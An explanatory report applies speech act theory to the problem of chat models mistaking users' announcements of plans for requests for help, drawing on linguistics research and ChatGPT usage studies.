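# When chat models mistake statements of intent for requests for help

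## What speech acts are and how chat models learn to answer them

Suppose a writer tells a chat model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight." The model could wish the writer luck, give some tips on rewriting, rewrite the whole chapter itself, or ask which of these the writer wants.

Encouragement is right if the writer was announcing a plan and wanted only an acknowledgement. The tips are right if the message was an indirect request for advice. The finished rewrite is right if the writer meant "do this for me", but badly wrong if the writer was looking forward to doing the work. The question suits an ambiguous message, though the writer has to take another turn to answer it, and it is somewhat pointless if the rest of the conversation made the meaning plain.

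The right reply depends on what the writer was doing by sending the message, and the wording alone does not determine that. The same seven words can have any of these meanings, so a model could process every word correctly and still send the wrong reply.

### Speaking as a kind of acting

The British philosopher J. L. Austin set out the modern theory of speech acts in *How to Do Things with Words*, a book of lectures published in 1962. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as promising, ordering, warning, apologising or resigning, and Austin argued that people who speak are usually also acting in this way. He called the kind of act an utterance performs its "illocutionary force", or force for short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future". A hearer who understands every word may still wonder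 whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. Force can also vary while the content stays the same. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" are a question, a command and a statement about the same state of the door.

In 1975 the philosopher John Searle sorted speech acts into five classes in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, mainly by their point, meaning what each act is for. Most later work starts from that list.

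| Class | What the speaker does | Example in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | Commits to something's being true | "Chapter three is twice as long as the others." |
| Directive | Tries to get the hearer to do something | "Cut chapter three to 4,000 words." |
| Commissive | Commits to doing something | "I'll paste in the new draft after dinner." |
| Expressive | Expresses a feeling about something | "Thanks for catching that typo." |
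| Declaration | Makes something so by saying it | "From here on, 'Draft B' means the version without the prologue." |

Searle himself called assertives "representatives". Questions count as directives because the speaker is trying to get the hearer to answer. Most declarations, such as firing someone or declaring war, require the speaker to hold a position in an institution. Searle exempted declarations about language itself, so a user can name a draft without holding any such position.

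The classes draw on a contrast that Searle took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in the cart. Both end up with identical lists. If the detective wrote "bacon" but the man bought pork chops, the detective can fix the mistake by correcting the list. But if the man was supposed to buy bacon, changing his list won't fix his mistake. Assertives are like the detective's list because the words have to match the world. Directives and commissives are like the shopper's list, since the hearer of a directive or the speaker of a commissive has to change the world to match the words.

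An announcement of intent, a statement that the speaker plans to do something, has no class of its own in Searle's classification. Searle treated announcing as a way of performing a speech act, not a type of speech act, and people can announce orders and promises as well as facts. Intending is not a speech act either, though expressing an intention usually is. The writer's message, taken as an announcement, might be an assertive (a report of a plan) or a commissive (a pledge to carry it out). The distinction hardly matters for the reply, because on either reading the writer plans to do the work.

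### Direct and indirect acts

People often phrase requests as questions or statements instead of commands, which makes them harder for chat models to handle. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" usually wants the salt, and a passenger who says "You're standing on my foot" wants the other person to move. These are indirect speech acts, in which the speaker performs one act by way of another. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) studied messages to ChatGPT and showed how many forms a single request can take. "Translate the song" is direct. "I need this song translated" is phrased as a statement and "Can you translate this song?" as a question about ability, while some users paste in the lyrics with no instruction.

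Searle's later book *Expression and Meaning* (1979) discusses the sentence "I want you to do it", which states what the speaker wants but is primarily a request. The writer's "I want to rewrite this chapter" has a similar form, but an "I want" sentence can just as well announce a plan.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who uses a statement to make a request must intend the hearer to take it as a request, and must make that intention possible to detect. The hearer then looks for the best explanation of why anyone would make the remark. Often the best explanation is a request, but some cases are doubtful. Someone who asks whether you intend to quit smoking probably hopes you will, but may not be suggesting it. The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further and argues that supposed indirect speech acts are only signs of what the speaker wants, and that the speaker performs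 no second speech act.

A chat model can misread a statement of intent whichever side of that dispute is right. Even on Bertolet's view, a sign that the speaker wants something to happen differs from a sign that the speaker wants *the hearer* to make it happen. The writer obviously wants a better chapter, but may not want the model to produce it.

### Three things people call intent

The word "intent" causes much confusion here because it can refer to the user's plan, what the user means by the message, or a further purpose behind both. Identifying one of these is not enough to identify the others. When a writer tells a model that they are going to rewrite a chapter tonight, the rewrite is the plan. The writer might mean "I'm telling you what I'm about to do" or "please do it for me". The further purpose might be to have something to show an editor on Monday, or to get over a bad week of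 writing.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction for language models between the words of an utterance, its purpose as an act, and its effects in the world. With "Can you pass the salt?", the act is a request, and the effect, if the request succeeds, is that someone passes the salt. A speaker's further purpose in saying something is close to an effect they hope for.

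AI researchers use "intent" for all of this and more. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wanted models to act on "the user's intention", which they took to include both following instructions and staying truthful, though many users never mention truthfulness. *DRInQ* (2026), a test of how models interpret questions in context, uses the term much more narrowly, with speech acts as "intent labels". This report also uses the narrower sense, in which intent is what the user means by the message, and so its force. A model can guess the user's further purpose correctly and still get this wrong. For example, it might infer that the user needs a good chapter by Monday and write one, when the user hadn't asked for anything.

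### How developers make a chat model

Whatever ability a chat model has to tell a request from an announcement comes from training, not from having Searle's classes programmed into it. Training starts with a base model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A base model continues documents, so it treats even a question, which has the form of a directive, as text to continue rather than something to answer. If the text is "What's the capital of France?", Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* points out, the model may continue with the same question about Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of such questions appear in its training data.

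Next, in fine-tuning, developers collect example dialogues in which an assistant replies well and train the model to produce similar replies. The best-known early account is by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, who built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and built a set of about 13,000 prompts with example replies. At first the contractors also had to write prompts, partly by inventing varied tasks, because users of the older GPT-3 did not often send it instructions. When the team later sorted customer prompts by use, 45.6% were requests for a piece of text and 8.4% were chat. These figures describe one model from 2022, and current training mixes may be quite different.

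Kenneth Li explains in The Gradient's *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* that the model only processes strings, so developers have to flatten a conversation into one long text with markers in it. In an ordinary chat product, each user message is followed by an assistant message. A friend who hears "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" can just nod, but a chat model has to write something, and it will answer "Good luck!" only if it has learned to prefer that to four paragraphs of advice.

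The third stage, preference optimization, works on such choices. People compare replies to the same message and mark which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a reply. They then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the chat model directly on the comparisons, making the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

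The people who compare replies are often not the people who wrote the messages. InstructGPT's contractors ranked replies to prompts that OpenAI's customers had sent, and Ouyang and colleagues caution that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers. A contractor given the writer's message would have had to guess its force and rank the four replies accordingly. Whether preference training pushes models towards help that nobody asked for is contested.

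RLHF is now only part of the training that follows pretraining. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) lists it alongside fine-tuning and a newer method that rewards results a computer can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics. A program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether the user wanted code, so models probably still learn about force mostly from example dialogues and human preferences.

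### Recognition failure and response failure

Suppose the writer was announcing a plan and the model sends back a finished chapter. The model may have assigned the wrong force to the message, taking an announcement for a request. That is a recognition failure. Or it may be able to identify the announcement correctly when someone asks, and yet reply as if it were a request, which is a response failure. (If the message was open to both readings even for a careful human reader, the model has merely guessed and been unlucky.)

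The bad reply looks the same in either case. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) found that when users needed emotional support, unrequested problem-solving reached 41.9% in the worst of 18 models, but that figure doesn't identify the cause. To find it, a researcher needs both the model's reply to a message and its answer to a separate question about what the user was doing in that message.

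Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, took both measurements for a neighbouring problem, factual questions with more than one possible answer, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. They tested ten models on 1,000 questions from an existing collection, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked outright whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%. When given the task of answering, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. This is the best evidence so far for something like response failure, but it has limits. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so their detection rates partly reflect a tendency to say "ambiguous". The answering task itself invited an answer. The models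 were also of the GPT-4.1 generation or older, and a missing year differs from an unclear force.

A wider gap appears in work on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave models short stories and asked both what a character knew and what the character would do next. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly and 28.9% of those about behaviour. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%. Much of the failure was thus recoverable without retraining, although Saxena and colleagues caution that this does not prove the model had all the needed knowledge beforehand. Predicting a character's behaviour is also a different task from answering a user.

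*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence of recognition failure. The researchers had models describe what the sender of a message wanted. For messages asking for personal advice or a verdict on the sender's conduct, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions. In a separate survey, people said they expect objective information more often from an AI than from a person asked the same question. When the researchers altered the internal patterns associated with the models' assumptions, the amount of flattery in the replies also changed. This suggests that the assumptions models describe affect their replies, and that misreading the sender causes some of the flattery.

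The distinction matters because a fix for one failure can be useless for the other. A model that mistakes announcements for requests needs better examples of the difference, or more context about the user. Telling it to help only when asked does little, because it already classifies the announcement as a request. More labelled examples would add little for a model that labels the message correctly and rewrites the chapter anyway. Fixing that model means changing which replies training rewards, or changing the instructions for how to reply to each kind of message.

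Response failure may have more than one cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an ability that the model has but does not use unprompted and internal representations that do not affect its choice of action. It also raises the possibility that models use such knowledge only when a situation looks like a test of it. A researcher provides that cue by asking "Is this a request or an announcement?", a question users don't ask.

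Correct labels can also mislead when a model is recalling an answer. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", which are odd because asserting something normally expresses belief in it. The models mostly recognised the oddity, but their written reasoning pointed to a recalled rule, and their judgements did not come from reasoning about what a speaker must believe to assert something. Similarly, a model that labels "Can you pass the salt?" a request may be remembering a stock example from writing on speech acts.

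## When "I want" makes a request and when it announces a plan

A writer who is unhappy with a chapter can bring up rewriting it in at least five ways. These differ in who is expected to do the rewriting, and so in what reply the writer would welcome.

| Message | Who is to rewrite | Reply that would usually satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| "I want you to rewrite this chapter." | The model | The rewritten chapter |
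| "I want this chapter rewritten." | Unstated, though often the model | The rewritten chapter, or a question about who is writing it |
| "I want to rewrite this chapter." | The writer | Interest in the plan, sometimes help with it |
| "I'm going to rewrite this chapter." | The writer, who has decided | An acknowledgement |
| "I wish I could rewrite this chapter." | Nobody, as things stand | Sympathy, or an offer if the model can remove the obstacle |

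"I want you to" specifies that the hearer should act. "I want this chapter rewritten" is a want-statement, a sentence in which the speaker states that they want something done without specifying who should do it. An author who says this to a ghostwriter is giving an instruction, but one who says it to a spouse is probably fretting about a deadline.

In "I want to rewrite this chapter", the speaker would do the rewriting. The speaker may also want to go to bed and may not have decided which to do, so help with the decision may be welcome. "I'm going to" implies that the speaker has decided, which leaves less for a hearer to contribute. "I wish I could" implies that something is stopping the speaker, at least for now. The hearer may be able to remove that obstacle if the speaker can't work out why the middle drags, but not if the book went to the printer on Monday.

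Any of the five can have another force in the right setting, but some become requests much more easily than others, depending on what the hearer has to assume to take them that way.

### How stating a wish can amount to asking

Searle, in *Indirect speech acts* (1979, first published in 1975), gives four conditions for a request. The speaker must be talking about a future act of the hearer, the hearer must be able to do it, the speaker must want the hearer to do it (the sincerity condition), and the utterance must count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. Speakers can make a request indirectly by bringing up one of these conditions. "Can you pass the salt?" is a question about the hearer's ability, "Will you pass the salt?" is a question about the hearer's future act, and "I want you to pass the salt" is a statement that the sincerity condition holds.

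Searle set out ten steps that lead a hearer from "Can you pass the salt?" to a request, though he did not think anyone goes through them consciously at dinner. A shorter version works for "I want you to rewrite this chapter":

1. The writer has told the hearer that they want the hearer to rewrite the chapter.
2. The writer is presumably cooperating in the conversation, so the remark has some point.
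3. Nothing in the setting suggests that the writer only wants to report a state of mind.
4. The remark therefore probably has a further point.
5. Wanting the hearer to do something is a condition of sincerely requesting it.
6. The hearer is able to rewrite the chapter, and the writer probably knows that.
7. No other point fits as well, so the writer is probably making a request.

If the message is instead "I want to rewrite this chapter," the hearer can still get through the first four steps, and may well conclude that the writer hopes for some response. But the fifth step fails, because wanting to do something yourself is not a condition of asking someone else to do it, and is often a reason not to ask. Searle's taxonomy pairs directives with a want and commissives with an intention. This message is closest to a commissive, since someone who wants to rewrite their own chapter is close to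 intending to do it.

A hearer can still infer a request from "I want to" by assuming that the speaker needs the hearer's help to act. Sometimes this assumption is so obvious that nobody notices it. A caller who says "I'd like to book a table for four" is the one doing the booking, but can't do it without the restaurant. "I want to cancel my subscription" and "I want to return these shoes" work the same way. A rule that treats "I want you to" as a request and "I want to" as an announcement would therefore misclassify all three. A better test is whether the speaker can do the thing without the hearer. A writer can rewrite a chapter alone, so by this test "I want to rewrite this chapter" announces a plan.

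Some philosophers doubt that hearers reason their way to these readings at all. Lepore and Stone, in *Explicit Indirection*, challenge the idea that the request in "Can you pass the salt?" simply reflects reasoning about the speaker's purposes. Searle's side has trouble explaining why "Are you able to reach the salt?" is much less natural as a request than "Can you reach the salt?", since both ask about the same ability. Convention must explain part of the difference. A chat model could learn such conventions from text without deriving anything, and it would then handle "I'd like to book a table" well but do rather badly with a want that has no customary reading.

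### Needs, and people whose job is to meet them

The psycholinguist Susan Ervin-Tripp studied requests and orders that Americans made at home and at work. Her 1976 paper *Is Sybil There?* sorts them into forms, including need statements such as "I need a match", plain imperatives, several kinds of question, and hints such as "The matches are all gone." She found need statements mainly between people of different rank. At work, a senior person would state a need to a subordinate whose job was to meet it. At home, small children did the same to their parents.

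In both settings everyone already knew who would act, so the speaker could leave it out. Israel and Sidner (1981) describe the same kind of omission more generally in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers' Plans*. A speaker may state only a goal and expect a response that meets it. A user who types "I need a cover letter for this job" to a chat model is doing this. The user and the model have roles about as settled as those of a doctor and a lab technician, and a reply of "I hope you find one!" would not help the user.

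But the speakers in Ervin-Tripp's examples state a need for a thing or a result. "I need to write a cover letter" describes something the speaker has to do, and people often say it just to complain about the evening ahead. Ervin-Tripp's subordinates had no reason to treat every such complaint as an order. Once a speaker had put a need to them, they knew from their role whose job it was to meet it. A model has to establish that the user is putting a need to it before it can infer anything from its own role.

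### Inferring a plan and removing the obstacle

In the late 1970s, the computer scientists James Allen and Raymond Perrault built a program that acted as the clerk at a railway information booth. Travellers asked it questions in simple English sentences, and it had to work out what they wanted.

*Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) treats speaking as part of a plan. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can do it, and effects, which hold afterwards. People combine actions to reach their goals. A hearer can work backwards from an utterance to a plan that would explain it. The hearer then looks through the plan for obstacles, defined as goals the speaker cannot easily achieve without help. A cooperative hearer tries to remove them.

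Suppose a traveller asks, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" and the clerk replies, "Yes, at 3:15." The clerk gets there as follows:

1. Taken literally, the traveller wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who want to know whether something is so often want it to be so. The traveller therefore plausibly wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk has to know the time in order to tell anyone, so the traveller plausibly wants the clerk to tell them.
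4. Telling people something has the effect that they know it, so the traveller wants to know the departure time.

The clerk has found two obstacles, and the short reply removes both. "Yes" settles whether the clerk knows, and "at 3:15" supplies the time.

None of this settles whether the traveller *asked* for the time. A parent leaving a child at the station might put the same question to the child and want only a yes or no. The traveller may likewise have wanted a yes or no, in which case the clerk added the time to be helpful. Or the traveller may have meant the clerk to go through all four steps, in which case the question was an indirect request. Perrault and Allen, in *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), express the difference with B for "believes" and W for "wants". In simplified form, the merely helpful clerk has reached

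B(clerk, W(traveller, *traveller knows the time*)),

and the clerk who has received a request has reached

B(clerk, W(traveller, B(clerk, W(traveller, *traveller knows the time*)))).

The second clerk believes that the traveller wanted the clerk to recognise the wish. The two clerks may give identical replies, but the difference shows when they can't give the time. A clerk can just answer a plain yes-or-no question, but owes the traveller a reason after a request.

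A user who wanted tips from a chat model but didn't ask for them may be as pleased to get them as a user who did ask, so a user's satisfaction is poor evidence that the model understood the message.

### Why the same reasoning can go wrong

Most of the help this reasoning produces is welcome. In a companion article from 1980, *Analyzing Intention in Utterances*, a traveller asks only when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk answers and adds the gate number. The traveller has to find the gate to board and may not know where it is.

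In another of Allen and Perrault's examples, a customer asks a store clerk, "Where are the steaks?" and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has worked out that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them. Allen and Perrault note that a clerk might do this even knowing that the customer intended to fetch them. They present this as cooperation, and a customer with a bad knee would agree, but one who likes to choose their own steak would not. The clerk who gives a traveller the gate number removes an obstacle and leaves the traveller to catch the train, whereas the store clerk takes over part of the customer's plan.

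Perrault and Allen derive a request from "I want the salt", a sentence that mentions no act by the hearer. The speaker wants to have the salt, and passing it is the obvious way for the hearer to bring that about, so the hearer concludes that the speaker meant them to work this out. Much the same reasoning can lead a model to write an unwanted chapter when a user says "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight." Rewriting would produce a better chapter, and the model can write one itself. If it treats that as the obvious way to reach the user's goal, it infers a request.

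Someone who wants the salt at dinner doesn't mind who passes it, but a writer who wants a better chapter may also want to be the one who writes it. Perrault and Allen's program had a rule that could have helped with this. It lowered the rating of any interpretation in which an action has effects that the speaker doesn't want. But the rule only works if the hearer realises that the writer wants to do the writing.

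A related rule treats a plan as less likely if it requires people to do things they can't do. Among people, this rules out many misreadings. A friend who hears about the chapter doesn't wonder whether to rewrite it, partly because the friend couldn't do it by morning. A chat model can draft almost any text within minutes, so the rule excludes very little for it. More capable models can take over a plan in more ways, so they need better evidence, beyond their ability to do it, that the user wants them to.

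Perrault and Allen also designed the program to favor intended readings, so it took the speaker to be making a request wherever that made sense. They made an exception for remarks that support several incompatible conclusions, which the program read more literally, because a speaker could not count on the hearer to pick the right one. The writer's remark fits this exception fairly well. It could lead to a rewrite, an outline, pacing tips or encouragement, and a writer who wanted one of these in particular had good reason to say which.

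The hearer can also be wrong about how the speaker expects to reach the goal. *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors* criticises earlier work for assuming that the person with the plan and the person inferring it hold the same beliefs about actions. A chat model may treat "give the chapter to a language model" as a normal way to get a chapter rewritten, even though the writer may never have considered it.

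### Offers of help that nobody requested

People often help each other without being asked, so unrequested help isn't an error in itself. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in detail, have examined how this happens. Kobin Kendrick and Paul Drew's 2016 paper on "recruitment" covers the ways one person comes to help another with a practical difficulty.

They arrange these ways of getting help on a scale. It starts with explicit requests, followed by reports of a need or trouble, such as saying that you are cold. Next come exclamations like "oh no", then visible signs of trouble, such as patting your pockets for keys. At the far end is trouble that someone else sees coming, as when a guest opens a door for a host whose hands are full. Requests put the other person under some obligation to help. Towards the far end, the other person has only an opportunity to help, and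 nobody can fairly complain if they don't take it.

Mentioning trouble falls somewhere between making a request and not making one. When someone says "I can't get the ending to work", the listener usually responds by offering to help. The speaker is free to refuse, and a refusal takes little time. If a guest asks "Shall I get that?" and their host says "I've got it", they have lost about two seconds.

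A chat model can offer help in one sentence at the end of an acknowledgement: "Good luck with it tonight. I'm happy to read the draft if that's useful." If it sends a finished rewrite instead, the writer has no chance to decline first. The model also lacks most of the evidence Kendrick and Drew describe, because it can't see the writer staring at the page. It knows only about the trouble users put into words, and "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" doesn't mention any.

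### Matching what the user meant with what the model does

A user's message may mean "do it", "advise me", "hear my plan", "hear my feelings" or "respond to my move in a game". The model can *act* (produce the text, make the change or continue the game), *explain* (give advice or instructions), *acknowledge* (show that it has understood and stop there) or *ask* the user a question.

| What the user meant | Model acts | Model explains | Model acknowledges | Model asks |
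|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it | Fits | Advice instead of action | Missed request | Fits if it needs a detail; otherwise a needless question |
| Advise me | Action instead of advice | Fits | Missed request | Fits if it needs a detail; otherwise a needless question |
| Hear my plan | Unrequested help (finished work) | Unrequested help (advice) | Fits | Fits if the question is about the plan; "What shall I do with it?" is needless |
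| Hear my feelings | Unrequested help (finished work) | Unrequested help (advice) | Fits | Fits if the question is about the feeling |
| Take my move in a game | Fits | Broken frame | Dropped move | Fits if the move is unclear; otherwise a needless question |

In a missed request, the model fails to recognise that the user has asked for something. In a needless question, the model asks about something that the user has already made clear or that wouldn't change the reply. In a broken frame, the model steps outside the game, for instance by explaining how locks work to a player whose character is picking one. In a dropped move, the model acknowledges what the player did ("Good idea!") but doesn't continue the story.

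When a model misses a request, the user has to ask again, which is annoying but quick. A user who gets unrequested advice has to read or skip it. Unrequested finished work can be worse, because a writer who has seen the model's version of the ending may find it hard to go back to their own. If the model can edit files, the user may also have to undo its changes.

A chat model needs more than a polite phrase to acknowledge a plan. *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (Mavridis, 2014) asks what response fits each kind of speech act. A robot should respond to a request for movement by making the movement, and to a statement such as "There is a red object at the left", or a naming such as "Let us call the small doll Daisy", mainly by updating what it keeps track of. Similarly, a chat model told "I'm going to cut the prologue" can reply in five words, but if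 it then suggests improvements to the prologue, it has not really acknowledged the plan.

### Four hard messages

A customer who types "I'd like to move my flight to Tuesday" to an airline's chat assistant is asking it to make the change, even though the customer is grammatically the one who moves the flight. The assistant should make the change or ask which booking the customer means, rather than list the steps for using the website. A user who types the same sentence to a general chat model with no access to the airline more likely wants advice, and the list of steps is then the right reply. The user's meaning depends partly on what they think the model can do. If they wrongly think it can change the booking, the model should say it can't before it explains anything.

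Suppose a user pastes in half an essay and writes, "I want this essay finished tonight." The pasted text suggests that the user wants the model to write the rest, since people seldom paste in a draft just to mention their plans. But the user may be a student who has to write every word and is setting a deadline, or who wants comments on the draft. Two or three readings fit about equally well and call for very different replies, so the model should ask whether to write the rest or comment on the draft, unless the earlier conversation makes this clear.

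A user playing a text adventure writes "I'm going to bed" just after their character reaches an inn. If this is a move in the game, replying "Good night, sleep well!" ignores it. If the player is logging off for the night, they don't want a pack of wolves to appear at the inn door. The model doesn't have to choose between these readings, although the table suggests it does. It can have the character bolt the door and fall asleep, and add that the story can pick up at dawn whenever the player returns. That reply would satisfy either kind of user. Tips on sleep hygiene would be wrong in both cases.

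The message "I'm telling my boss tomorrow that I'm leaving, and I have no idea how to start" combines two acts. The first half announces a plan, and the second reports a problem in a way that is close enough to a request that most people would offer advice. A model that replies "Good luck!" responds only to the announcement, while one that writes a full script for the meeting treats the whole message as a request. A better reply would acknowledge the decision and suggest an opening line or two, without discussing whether to resign, which the user has already decided. The rows of the table therefore apply to each act separately, since a reply can suit one and not the other.

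In all four cases the model has to use context well, and some evidence suggests that models are inconsistent at this. *DRInQ* tests it by asking the same question in different situations. "Don't you feel cold?" means "please close the window" when a timid guest says it to a host beside an open window, but it would mean something else from a parent looking at a child without a coat. On the 400 hardest items, *DRInQ* reports scores between 45% and 67% for twelve models of the GPT-5 generation and earlier, against 88% for people, though its introduction gives the best model 76%. The researchers picked some of these items because models and people disagreed about them, which exaggerates the gap. When the models were wrong, they often chose readings that people judged too strong or poorly supported by the context. People also agreed with the intended reading less often when it was a request or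 an offer than when it was an insult or a rhetorical remark, so some of the difficulty is in the messages themselves.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 102 indirect requests in Korean and English, each paired with a picture of the situation. The models did worse as the requests became less direct, from customary forms to faint hints. But every item was a request, and the model only had to choose which one, so treating everything people said to it as a request would not have lowered its score.

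### Is everything typed to an assistant a request?

Some people would say that such a model is right, because typing a statement into a chat product makes it a request. People tell their friends about their plans because friends are interested. They open a chat product to get something done, and typing takes effort, so a user who tells the model about a chapter must want something in return. Searle's and Ervin-Tripp's accounts can also support this view. Searle's hearer assumes that a remark has a point. Ervin-Tripp's need statements work as requests because the hearer has a job to do, and an assistant's job is to help. There is a precedent in older machines, too. As Mavridis recounts, conversational robots of the early 1990s could handle no speech act except requests, so there was no use in saying anything else to them.

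The objector's argument shows that the user wants a response, but the acknowledgement that "hear my plan" asks for is also a response. To conclude that the user is requesting help, the objector has to assume that nobody opens a chat product to think aloud, share news or play a game, and people do all of these.

Even if every message were a request, we couldn't tell from its location what the user was requesting, so most of the errors in the table would remain.

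Some statements that users type to an assistant make no sense as requests for help, such as "I'm going to paste the chapter in three parts." The user wants the model to wait. A model that starts revising after the first part has ignored the announcement, and the user will probably have to stop it and start again. The setting can also count against reading a sentence as a request. Perrault and Allen imagine someone who walks into a room of job applicants, says that they want to know how many can write a sorting program, and then asks each one, "Can you write a sort/merge?" The words could be a request for a program, but in this setting they are a plain question about ability.

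The fact that a user typed a sentence into a text box is evidence about whether it is a request, but the strength of that evidence depends on the product. In a translation tool, which people use for one purpose, "I want to say this politely" is almost certainly a request for a translation. In a general chat product, it might be the start of a conversation about a difficult relative. Evidence from the rest of the conversation can easily outweigh this. A pasted draft suggests that the user is making a request, while having already turned down two offers of help suggests that they aren't.

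How sure a model should be before it helps depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, *u* the harm of giving it to someone who doesn't, and *m* the harm of making someone who does want it ask again. Helping has the lower expected harm when *p* is greater than *u*/(*u* + *m*). If an unwanted rewrite is three times as bad as an extra turn, the model should be more than 75% sure before it starts rewriting. It can be much less sure before making a one-line offer, because an unwanted offer does much less harm. Whether a typical "I want to" message meets the 75% threshold depends on how often people send one without wanting help.

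## How often users state something without asking for help

Two teams have sorted large samples of ChatGPT messages by what users were doing with them. Neither team had a category for statements of intent, but both estimated the share of messages that ask for nothing. Two linguists put it at about 2% of prompts, while OpenAI's researchers put it at 11% to 14% of messages. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team labelled messages that fit no other category.

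### A corpus made almost entirely of requests

Šekrst and Karlić took 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025 from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that users had made public through the chat products' share function. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each prompt as either a directive or "phatic", meaning it mainly kept up social contact, as "Hello!" and "Thanks!" do. GPT-5.5 made a second pass, and the two linguists then checked and corrected the labels.

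| What they counted | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directives, as a share of all prompts | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Indirect forms, as a share of directives | 34.3% | 41.7% |
| Statements ("I need this song translated"), as a share of indirect forms | 51.3% | 47.6% |
| Questions ("Can you translate this song?"), as a share of indirect forms | 24.8% | 12.4% |
| Fragments ("translate song"), as a share of indirect forms | 12.5% | 21.7% |
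| Pasted material with no instruction, as a share of indirect forms | 11.3% | 18.3% |
| Prompts leaving the wanted action unstated, as a share of task requests | 37.1% | 52.0% |

The last row measures whether a message names the action the user wants, which is different from whether the request is indirect. "I need this song translated" is indirect but names the action. "Continue" is a direct command that doesn't name one, and neither does "Here is the song".

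The number of phatic prompts fell from 23 to 16, which could easily be chance. The rise in unstated actions is much too large to be chance, but part of it comes from a difference in the samples. The 2025 sample had a larger share of messages sent partway through a conversation, which can rely on what came before. Among opening messages alone, the share with an unstated action rose from 32.4% to 44.6%. ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and the new users may write differently from those who were there in 2023.

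Šekrst and Karlić think users have learned how much they can leave out of a request. Someone who would once have typed "translate this to English" now types "to English" and trusts the model to infer the rest. If that's right, a model has to be good at recognizing requests that don't look like requests, and a model that is good at this will sometimes see a request in a message that doesn't contain one.

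### Where a plan ends up in the coding

Under Šekrst and Karlić's annotation instructions, the message "I'm going to rewrite this chapter tonight" is a poor fit for "phatic" because, although it asks for nothing, it isn't a greeting or a thank-you. It also has none of the three direct forms: an imperative, a phrase like "I ask you to", or a question seeking information.

The annotator still has to decide whether the prompt is indirect. "Yes" means that it requests a task indirectly, and "no" means that it contains one of the direct forms. The announcement does neither, but the instructions give no third option. The annotator will most likely label it an indirect request in the form of a statement, the same category as "I need an essay."

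This gap follows from Šekrst and Karlić's stated assumption that users design every prompt to get a response, and that every prompt is therefore basically a directive. They list commissives when they summarise Searle, but their coding has no label for them. They give "I'll see you later" as an example of a phatic prompt because it is a way of saying goodbye, although it has the form of a commitment. The 98% figure therefore can't show whether everything people type to an assistant is a request, because the coding more or less assumes that it is.

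In 2025, 195 of the corpus's 1,000 prompts were statements that the linguists coded as indirect requests, and another 16 were phatic. Announcements therefore can't exceed about a fifth of the sample, unless there are more among the fragments or in prompts that also contain a request. The real number is surely far lower, because people do write "I need an essay" to ask for one.

Shared chats may also underrepresent statements made without a request. Šekrst and Karlić point out that people may share the chats they find successful or entertaining. Someone who told the model about their evening plans has little reason to publish the conversation. The linguists also didn't calculate how far annotators agreed beyond chance, so nobody knows whether another pair would have separated statements from requests in the same way.

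### Asking, doing and expressing

OpenAI's study used a far larger sample and different categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each message with one of three categories, using the ten messages before it as context.

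| Label | What the user wants | Whole period | Late June 2025 | Work messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Information or advice, to be better informed or to decide better | 49% | 51.6% | 35% |
| Doing | A task performed, or output that the model mainly creates | 40% | 34.6% | 56% |
| Expressing | Neither information nor a task | 11% | 13.8% | 9% |

Expressing made up just under 8% of messages in July 2024, so its share grew by more than half in a year. By June 2025, users on these plans were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day. If the sample is representative, about 360 million of those messages made no request.

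Many of the expressing messages must have been thanks, greetings and the like. Fewer than a quarter could have been about feelings or games, since only 1.9% of all messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were about games and role play. Expressing messages also made up 9% of work messages.

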